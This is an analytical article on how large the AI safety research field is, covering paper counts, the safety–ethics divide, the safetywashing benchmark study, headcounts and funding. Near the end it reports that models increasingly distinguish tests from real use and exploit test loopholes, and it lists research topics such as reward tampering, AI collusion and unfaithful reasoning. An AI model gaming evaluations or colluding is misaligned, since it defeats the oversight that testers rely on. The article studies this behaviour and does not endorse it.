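| Toner and Acharya | Eight clusters | Robustness, interpretability and reward learning | Adversarial examples |
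| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers, to 2023 | Work motivated by the need for safe AI | Noise and outliers |
| Three-conference count | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | Narrow definition | Interpretability, alignment training |
| Silva and Oduro | Ten conferences | Narrow definition | Interpretability, red-teaming |

The definition of safety can determine which topic comes first. Silva and Oduro counted 1,778 papers on fairness and discrimination at ten conferences and classified them as ethics. If these papers counted as safety, fairness would make up 45% of the combined total (1,778 ÷ 3,960) and interpretability only 19%. ETO's definition excludes purely theoretical arguments about fairness, but even if that removed half of the fairness papers, fairness would still rank above interpretability. A broad definition would also include research on the reliability of narrower systems,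 which would lower both shares without changing their order.

The mix of topics also varies by venue, even when the definition stays the same. Almost half of the NeurIPS and ICML papers that Silva and Oduro classed as ethics are about privacy. The papers at FAccT and AIES, the two largest ethics conferences in their corpus, are spread across governance, participation and accountability. Technical conferences also publish little on AI policy, which helps explain why policy, strategy and forecasting together account for only 27 of the 2,182 safety papers.

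Search terms can have a similar effect. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted their 383 papers into eight kinds of risk, and the largest was noise and outliers, such as wrong labels in training data or corrupted images. They searched for AI papers with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". In statistics, "robust" has long described methods that tolerate bad data, so the search would find many papers of this kind. The smallest category was undesirable behaviour, which includes work on whether an AI system would let people correct it. The conference studies, which covered a very different set of papers, also found that this kind of research is rare.

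*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) expanded this collection to 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. The larger set covers subjects such as self-improving AI systems and models that develop their own goals during training. It also includes several methods specific to language models, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning.

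They then compared these papers with 1,775 from FAccT and AIES. Out-of-distribution errors and backdoor attacks appeared only in the vocabulary of the safety papers, while the ethics papers focused on fairness and algorithmic bias. Explainability was prominent in both. By this comparison, two of the five themes ETO highlights are typical of safety research, two are typical of ethics research, and one is shared.

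## Are AI safety and AI ethics one research field or two?

AI safety and AI ethics are two fields with a large overlap. Safety and ethics researchers seldom discuss each other's positions, but both groups work on explaining models, testing them and teaching them human values. The fields are probably less separate than they appear in the best-known statistics, because the studies behind those statistics sorted papers and authors in ways that created some of the separation.

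### How the answer changes the totals

A broad definition of AI safety, such as ETO's, counts a method for correcting a biased credit-scoring model as safety research, while a narrow one counts it as ethics. Silva and Oduro used language models to sort papers from ten conferences into safety and ethics, so their counts can be used to estimate how much the choice of definition changes the amount of safety research.

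| Field | Papers in 2020 | Share | Papers in 2025 | Share | Growth in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 34 | 0.5% | 1,282 | 6.4% | × 13 |
| Ethics | 318 | 4.6% | 1,213 | 6.0% | × 1.3 |
| Both (calculated) | 352 | 5.1% | 2,495 | 12.4% | × 2.4 |

Counting AI safety and AI ethics as one field would almost double the 2025 share of AI research and reduce the rise from thirteenfold to 2.4-fold. Over all six years, the share would be 9.2% instead of 3.1%. Adding only the papers on fairness and discrimination to safety would make it 5.7%.

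Ethics papers stayed at about 5% to 7% of accepted papers. Their number almost quadrupled, but the conferences nearly tripled in size.

Safety overtook ethics in 2025 by only 69 papers, so a small change in the definitions would reverse the order. For example, excluding the roughly 417 safety papers on interpretability or monitoring would put ethics ahead by 1,213 to 865. Safety's lead is larger at the machine learning and language processing conferences, where it had 1,255 papers to 836 for ethics. Without the interpretability and monitoring papers, the two would be about level there.

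Those technical conferences published 97% of the safety papers in 2020–2025, while the three ethics conferences published only 63. The technical conferences also published about two-thirds of the ethics papers, so a search limited to FAccT and AIES would miss most ethics research. The ethics conferences' share of ethics papers fell from 40% in 2020–2022 to 32% in 2023–2025. Over the six years, the technical conferences published more ethics papers (about 2,780) than safety papers (2,119).

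### Where the division comes from

According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), AI safety and AI ethics both began to take shape in the mid-2010s, as AI systems came into practical use. Safety researchers began with alignment and system safety. Ethics researchers focused on principles such as fairness, privacy and accountability, and paid particular attention to the experiences of affected communities.

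Relations between the two groups have often been poor. Häggström (2024) recalls a talk in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then new to safety research, said he had recently thought the two names meant roughly the same thing, but had since learned that the communities "despise each other". Häggström calls this exaggerated but partly true. The linguist Emily Bender rejected the idea of a "schism" in a 2023 post reproduced by OODA Loop. She called the idea ahistorical and contrasted people who fantasize about all-powerful AI with those who study harms that are already happening.

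Other writers doubt that there are two clear sides. *Views on AI Aren't Binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) calls the division a false binary and describes the communities as overlapping. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds that safety researchers commonly define their field as work to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. That definition would cover much of AI ethics, because discrimination by an AI system is such a harm.

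### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the divide through co-authorship. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences and kept the 6,442 that a keyword search and then a language model identified as safety or ethics research. They then linked every two authors who had written a paper together. About 83% of the links joined authors from the same community.

This percentage measures homophily, the tendency of people to connect with others like themselves. If five safety researchers and five ethics researchers have 12 links among them, and two of those links cross between the fields, homophily is 10 ÷ 12, or 83%. If the researchers had chosen partners at random, it would be about 44%, because only 20 of the 45 possible pairs come from the same field. But if nine of the ten worked in safety, random choice would give 80%, and a homophily of 83% would show almost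 no preference. Roytburg and Miller's two communities have similar numbers of links, and their figures imply a chance level of about 51%, well below 83%.

The study's weak point is how the researchers assigned authors to communities. They scored each paper by the share of its safety and ethics keywords that were about safety, and scored each author the same way across all of that author's papers. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 1,233 had only safety keywords, 1,003 had only ethics keywords and 2,328 (51%) had both.

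Roytburg and Miller describe the 83% as collaborations between authors who focus exclusively on one field. That can't be right, because if an author with only safety keywords had written a paper with an author with only ethics keywords, the paper's keywords would have put at least one of them in the mixed group. The 17% of links that cross between the fields must therefore involve mixed authors, whom Roytburg and Miller must have assigned to one field or the other.

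Their other percentages support this reading. They report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links stay within their own field. This implies that for every 100 links within safety, there are 77 within ethics and 36 between the two. So 177 of every 213 links stay within a field, which matches the 83.1% they report and leaves no links for a separate mixed group.

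So half of the authors in the network have used the vocabulary of both fields, which is evidence against a deep divide. But keywords are a crude guide. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", and the ethics list includes "transparency", so some authors will appear to have worked in both fields when they haven't. The language model removed irrelevant papers but didn't correct the keyword scores.

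The method also makes co-authors look more alike than they are. Suppose two people have each written two papers, including one they wrote together. Half of each person's record is the same paper, so their scores will tend to match even if their other papers have nothing in common. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by randomly shuffling the labels among authors, but shuffling removes this automatic similarity along with any real preference for similar co-authors. A better test would label each author using only the papers that the pair did not write together.

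The network leaves out the 16,126 authors with a single paper in the set, 78% of the total. Excluding them was reasonable, since two such authors who wrote together would always have identical scores. But the network therefore provides little information about newcomers or people who wrote on safety or ethics once and moved on.

### How fragile are the links?

The abstract of *Mind the Gap!* also states that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but the results table gives the figure for authors. Roytburg and Miller found the shortest chain of co-authors connecting each safety author to each ethics author. The 5% of authors with the most links, about 230 people, appeared on 88.1% of these chains.

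The chains between the two fields rely on very few authors, but the same authors appeared on 86.4% of the chains when the labels were random. Prolific authors lie on most short routes between any two groups in a network of this kind. The reliance on a few authors therefore shows that AI researchers in general are linked by a few well-connected people, and is hardly evidence about safety and ethics in particular.

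The lengths of the chains suggest that the two groups are modestly separated. A chain of five steps or fewer connected 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when labels were assigned at random. The share was 23.6% for pairs of safety authors but only 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors, so ethics authors were slightly further from one another than from safety authors.

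### Shared and distinct concerns

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for overlap between 1,780 safety papers and 1,775 ethics papers. The ethics papers are the complete proceedings of AIES and FAccT since 2018. Safety has no equivalent conference, so its papers came from several sources.

Some subjects belonged almost entirely to one field. Only ethics researchers gave much attention to people who can't appeal an automated decision, software that manages workers, or data collected without consent. Safety researchers were nearly alone in studying tampering with an AI agent's reward signal, collusion between AI systems, and written reasoning that doesn't reflect how a model reached its answer. Other subjects appeared in both fields, usually with a different emphasis.

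| Shared subject | Emphasis in ethics | Emphasis in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining models | Whether people affected by a decision get a usable explanation | How a model works internally |
| Benchmarks | Fair outcomes | Poor performance, misuse and uncontrollable capabilities |
| Governance | Who is accountable or liable | Whether systems stay robust and reliable |
| Data that changes after training | Whether a model remains fair | Whether it keeps performing well |
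| Human values | Drawing out the values of different people | Learning preferences from behaviour or feedback |

To measure the overlap, one of the two authors labelled every paper using a combined list of both fields' risks and remedies. Even among papers that did not engage with the other field, 17% of the labels on ethics papers came from the safety list, and 28% of the labels on safety papers came from the ethics list. No second person checked the labels.

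Researchers in each field rarely discussed the other directly. GPT-6 Luna, a language model, scored each paper on how much it engaged with the other field and how much it combined the two fields' ideas, and classed 95.4% of the papers as "disengagement". Another 72 papers set the two fields' concerns side by side without much debate, 59 engaged with the other field and tried to combine its concerns with their own, and 32 attacked it. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other field (1.48% against 0.34%).

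The 95.4% includes every paper that doesn't discuss the tension, even though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss it. Someone who writes about corrupted training images has no obvious reason to take a position on AI ethics. The study also lacks a comparison with other neighbouring fields, such as computer vision and robotics, whose papers may ignore each other just as often. The scores are uncertain too, because the researchers' own ratings agreed only moderately with the model's (kappa 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas). Agreement reached 0.68 and 0.62 only after the researchers had read the model's reasons and changed some of their ratings.

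Some of the separation comes from the choice of sources. FAccT and AIES attract work on law, participation and social effects, while most ethics papers appear at technical conferences and are missing from this collection. Many of the missing papers concern the mathematics of fairness or privacy, and probably have more in common with safety research. For safety, the collection draws on laboratories known for that work. Comparing safety and ethics papers from the same conference, such as NeurIPS, would show how much of the difference remains.

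### Racial harm

Silva and Oduro argue that the split leaves serious harms outside the better-supported field. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who held that modern Western thought treats the white, middle-class man as if he stood for all humanity. In their view, the usual definition of AI safety does the same, so some people's suffering counts as a catastrophe while other people's counts as bias. They note that most AI companies' safety frameworks set no threshold at which racial discrimination would trigger safeguards, with Nvidia and Cohere as partial exceptions.

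They tested the argument by stating in advance which findings would contradict it. For example, if racial harm had a place in safety research, papers on race should have become more common at technical conferences as safety grew there. They found 254 papers with a substantial focus on race. The three ethics conferences published 139 of these (55%), but only 2.5% of all the papers. The four machine learning conferences published 30 of the papers on race.

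Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race, six of them only as an attribute in a dataset. None named Black communities, while at least 77 ethics papers did. Safety researchers develop toxicity filters, but even the studies that found such filters harming speakers of African American English described the problem in the language of ethics.

Part of this result follows from the definitions, because Silva and Oduro class most work on social bias as ethics. But they also recorded each abstract's vocabulary separately, and only 3 of the 254 papers described racial harm in safety terms. This is good evidence that researchers don't think of racism as a safety problem, but weaker evidence about why they don't.

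Safety papers may rarely mention race because safety researchers seldom write about people at all. Only 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. If safety papers also rarely mention women, children or disabled people, a general focus on models would largely explain the omission of race. Silva and Oduro did not report how mentions of race compare with mentions of these other groups.

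Their figures also don't show that safety research displaced work on race. Ethics papers focused on race rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, faster than the conferences grew. These papers remained 5% to 7% of ethics research, so moving the boundary between safety and ethics would not by itself produce many more of them.

### Should the fields stay separate?

The dispute is partly about priorities. Some ethics researchers argue that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent away from helping people whom AI already harms. Asked about such harms, the physicist Max Tegmark replied that they will stop mattering if everyone is dead. Silva and Oduro, who quote him, object that what counts as catastrophic depends on who is judging. Paper counts can't settle which problems deserve more effort, but the steady share of ethics papers gives no sign that safety's growth has reduced ethics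 research overall.

Supporters of separation can point to real differences in the work. *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, a post on an effective altruism forum, argues that the fields have little in common because they are solving such different problems, though its author is unsure of the reasoning. Researchers can audit a hiring system by comparing its decisions about real applicants. They can't study an AI takeover that way, because none has happened, so they rely on theory and experiments with models. Reviewers who know only one kind of evidence may misjudge the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that separate communities can pursue independent ideas without diluting them to reach agreement.

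Those who favour closer ties argue that separation wastes effort because each field may reinvent methods the other already has. Roytburg and Miller suggest using interpretability tools from safety research to audit models for bias, and using public consultation methods from ethics research to decide which values a model should follow. They also propose benchmarks that test a model's fairness and resistance to jailbreaks together.

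Joint tests would be most useful where fixing one field's problem worsens the other's, as when a toxicity filter penalises a dialect. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a mathematical proof that training a model to be both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. Yet none of the 59 papers that tried to connect the fields dealt with robustness to attack.

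## Does a small share of papers mean that safety is neglected?

A small share of papers doesn't by itself mean that safety is neglected. It suggests that few researchers work on safety, but it can't show how many should, or whether their work reduces risk. Headcounts and funding estimates make the field look even smaller, but they leave out much of the work that paper counts include.

### How the 2% figure spread

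ETO shared its 2% figure exclusively with the news site Semafor, which reported it in April 2024. Semafor added that safety made up 5% of American AI papers and 1% of Chinese ones. Two days later, DailyAI ran the story under the headline *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety*.

Semafor also pointed out that CSET, which ETO is part of, had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, whose main backer is a major advocate of AI safety. That is a reason to check the figure, but ETO's definition did not favour the funder's case, because a narrow definition would have made safety look much more neglected.

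In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, May 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wrote that "only an estimated 1-3% of AI publications are on safety", citing ETO's Almanac and Toner and Acharya's study of research clusters. They had consulted the Almanac on 12 February, so they did not get the number from Semafor. They don't explain how they arrived at the range. Toner and Acharya covered only three areas of safety, so of the two sources, only the Almanac measures the field as a whole.

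Bengio and colleagues also called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. That demand did not depend on the 1–3% estimate, because it already appears in the October 2023 version, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which has no publication figure.

The *Science* paper has been influential, with 232 citations in one Scopus count. In a 2024 University of Oxford press release, co-author Jan Brauner said that the AI world was pushing capabilities "with safety and ethics as an afterthought".

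*Safety Research & Resources*, a page on a wiki about AI risk, still repeats the estimate that safety makes up 1–3% of AI research. It gives the estimate alongside headcounts for 2025, although the Almanac data behind it end in 2022. The estimate is still roughly right for the whole literature, where safety's share was about 3% in 2019–2024, but it is out of date for the leading conferences, where even a narrow definition of safety gives about 6% for 2025.

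Two studies from 2026 use their own newer data to argue that problems other than safety are neglected. Silva and Oduro argue that racial harm is neglected while safety research grows. Chalkidis and Søgaard make a similar case about addiction to AI products and about deskilling, in which people lose abilities because they rely on AI. At leading conferences, they found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling. But researchers who study these problems may well publish in psychology or education journals, so a low count at technical conferences is weak evidence that nobody is working on them.

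### From a small share to neglect

A 2% share means that safety is neglected only if papers are a fair measure of effort, the effort reduces risk, and the problem needs more effort than it gets. Publication counts can't establish the last condition. In *how much of ai labs research is safety*, Finke measures what share of company research is about safety. He treats what that share should be as a separate question, though he thinks it should be very high.

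The same count can look large or small depending on the comparison. Semafor's reporter suggested that 30,000 safety papers was a significant number for such a young technology, and asked how many papers on car safety had appeared before the Model T. But people could learn about car safety from individual crashes, while those who fear an irreversible loss of control over AI think much of the research has to be done beforehand.

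Safety's share also depends on how much other research there is. If ETO's corpus gained 500,000 articles on using AI in farming and medicine, safety's share would fall from 3.0% to 2.4% with no drop in safety research. It may be more useful to compare safety research with research on the systems that cause most of the concern. Chalkidis and Søgaard found about 900 papers on generative AI at leading conferences in 2022 and about 9,000 in 2025, while safety papers rose from about 600 to more than 2,000. Safety papers therefore went from two for every three on generative AI to fewer than one for every four, even though their share of all papers grew. The comparison is rough because some of the safety papers concern other kinds of AI.

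Some papers also take much more work than others. A team might spend a few weeks testing chatbots with a list of forbidden questions, while another spends a year working out how a model represents facts, and each project counts as one paper. Counting papers also doesn't measure their usefulness, since a method that every large developer adopts could do more for safety than a hundred papers that nobody uses.

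Much company research is never published. According to Semafor, technology companies would argue that safety is built into their ordinary work. Some safety work probably is, but outsiders can't check how much.

Bengio and colleagues give a better reason than the percentage to think safety is neglected. They argue that developers can improve capabilities by training bigger models with more computing power, but that many safety problems won't be solved this way and need dedicated research. They add that there has been comparatively little work on many of these problems, so more might bring progress. If they are right, even a large safety field could be too small, though a small field matters less if safety mostly improves along with capability.

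### Does safety research mainly measure capability?

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether more capable models automatically score better on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. It defines safetywashing as presenting capability improvements as progress on safety.

They began with 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put all the scores on the same scale and combined them using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mix of benchmarks on which the models differ most. That mix explained about 71% of the variation among the chat models, and they used each model's score on it as its capability score.

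They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are exactly reversed. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
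|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 0.33 |
| GCG | Resisting jailbreaks generated by a computer | −0.28 |
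| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with capability. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low, while the capability benchmarks had a correlation of 0.68 with one another on average. They also compared safety scores with the computing power used to train each model, where they could estimate it, and found much the same pattern.

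Small choices in how to measure a property can change the result completely. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. Another, root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20. The reason is that the Brier score adds two things together. If *c* is the model's confidence and *a* is how often it is right at that confidence, then on average

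$$\text{Brier score} = (a-c)^2 + a(1-a)$$

The first term of the Brier score measures calibration, and the second falls as a good model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model gives every answer 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, while another gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first term is zero for each. But their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, and since lower is better, the more accurate model appears better calibrated.

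Ren and colleagues suggest three reasons why capability research gets called safety research. People may assume that anything from a safety team or a famous safety researcher is about safety. Companies want to look responsible, and researchers want to appeal to funders who support safety. They did not measure how often each reason applies.

They recommend that anyone proposing a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, and that researchers concentrate on problems that bigger models won't solve. On its *Research Projects* page, the Center for AI Safety, where the lead authors worked, similarly rules out research that makes models safer only by making them more capable in general.

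Readers raised several objections under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the study by its authors. One pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer and may have had more safety training, so the correlation could come from that training rather than from capability. The correlation would also change if developers started removing knowledge about weapons from their best models, and someone could lower it on purpose by choosing which models to test. One of the study's authors agreed that the correlations depend on the models and do not show cause and effect, but defended them as a practical starting point. He thought the method worked best on models trained in similar ways.

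Another reader noted that a correlation doesn't show how much the scores differ. If the weakest model scores 80 on a safety test and the strongest scores 81, the correlation could be perfect, but the difference would be too small for a company to advertise as a breakthrough. An author largely accepted this too.

The sample is also small. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.7, so the study can't reliably classify benchmarks near the cutoff. The most extreme results are much more reliable. But all the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the authors expected some correlations to change. TruthfulQA, for example, had been less closely tied to capability among weaker models.

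A safety property that correlates highly with capability can still be valuable. If better models make fewer false statements, their users benefit. But ordinary capability research will probably bring that improvement anyway, and counts of safety papers leave that research out. The strongly negative correlations for weapons knowledge show that this can't be relied on for every risk.

These findings don't show what fraction of safety papers are really about capability. Alignment training and scalable oversight, two areas whose usual benchmarks closely track capability, account for 621 of the 2,328 safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS (27%). But a researcher who compares two training methods on the same model holds most of its capability constant, so the correlation between benchmark scores and capability across models matters much less. Ren and colleagues did not test interpretability, the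 largest topic, because it had no well-established benchmarks. Their results for jailbreaks suggest that much of the work on red-teaming and safeguards addresses problems that greater capability doesn't solve.

### Counting people and money

*Safety Research & Resources* gives a 2025 headcount of about 600 full-time technical researchers and 500 people working on governance and policy. The person who made the count searched for safety organisations and used their websites, staff pages and publications to estimate how many people at each worked on safety. The count's two published versions differ slightly, with 620 or 604 technical staff and 489 or 500 others.

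The estimates for individual organisations are rough. The count lists 30 technical safety researchers at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic, and readers thought both figures were too low. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley put its technical staff at about 18, not the 10 listed. The count also largely left out Chinese groups. On the other hand, it lists 25 non-technical staff at a Cambridge research centre, and a member of that centre thought only about a quarter of its work concerned the risks of advanced AI.

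A headcount of about 1,100 seems hard to reconcile with ETO's 56,000 safety articles for 2019–2024, or about 9,300 a year. If the 600 technical researchers had written them all, they would have averaged more than 15 each per year.

Both figures can be right because they cover different people. The headcount covers organisations that specialise in safety and a few university groups, while ETO counts any relevant article by anyone. Forty professors who each spend a tenth of their time on safety do as much work as four full-time researchers. The headcount would probably miss all of them, but together they could easily publish forty papers a year. Such occasional authors are common. In Roytburg and Miller's collection of safety and ethics papers, 78% of authors appeared only once.

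ETO's broad definition explains much of the remaining difference, because it includes work such as making a medical image classifier more robust, and an engineer doing that is unlikely to work for a safety organisation. The paper count and the headcount are much more consistent under a narrow definition. At ICLR and ICML in 2026, 150 safety papers had a connection to a listed safety organisation or funder. That is one paper for every four technical researchers in the headcount, which is plausible for organisations that also publish preprints and blog posts.

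Growth rates depend on the measure too. *Safety Research & Resources* reports that the technical safety workforce grows by 21% a year, compared with 30–40% for work on capabilities, and concludes that safety is falling further behind. ETO's paper counts show the opposite. The workforce figure mostly leaves out researchers outside specialist safety organisations, who wrote many of the additional papers.

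Safety looks smallest when measured by funding. *Field Building Analysis*, another page on the same wiki, estimates philanthropic funding for AI safety at $110–130 million in 2024. The wiki also cites a ratio of 10,000 to 1 between spending on AI and spending on safety, which it credits to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. That ratio counts only about $10 million of public-sector research as safety spending, so it implies that companies spend about $100 billion on AI. Adding $120 million of philanthropic money to the safety side reduces the ratio to about 770 to 1.

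Even the lower ratio leaves out what companies spend on their own safety teams, which could easily exceed all the philanthropic money. It also compares research grants with budgets that pay for data centres and products. The funding gap is evidence that independent safety researchers have few resources, but it can't be compared directly with a 2% or 3% share of papers.

There is no agreed target for any of these measures. One reader compared the headcount with the roughly 690,000 full-time green jobs in the United Kingdom. The person who made the count replied with two extremes: the Apollo programme, which employed about 400,000 people, and the law of gravitation, which one person discovered.

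### What citations show

Safety research gets more attention per paper than AI research overall. In its 2018–2023 edition, ETO found that safety articles averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for all AI articles. If safety made up 2% to 3% of articles, it received about 3.5% to 5% of citations.

Safety articles are newer on average, so their age doesn't explain this lead. A better explanation is that the United States produces a larger share of safety research than of AI research overall, and leading conferences probably publish a larger share of it too. A fairer test would compare safety papers with other papers from the same conference and year. A few famous papers could also account for much of the lead.

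Citations show that other researchers found a paper useful or worth discussing, which counts against the idea that the AI field ignores safety work. But they don't show that the paper made anyone safer. Researchers might cite a paper on jailbreaks, for example, because they want to build a stronger attack.

Finding out whether safety research reduces risk would require checking whether developers adopt its methods and whether their systems then fail less often. Some recent evidence is discouraging. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that it has become harder to test models reliably before release, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. This happened while the number of safety papers was rising quickly. The problem could have been worse without that research, but paper and citation counts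 cannot measure the difference.
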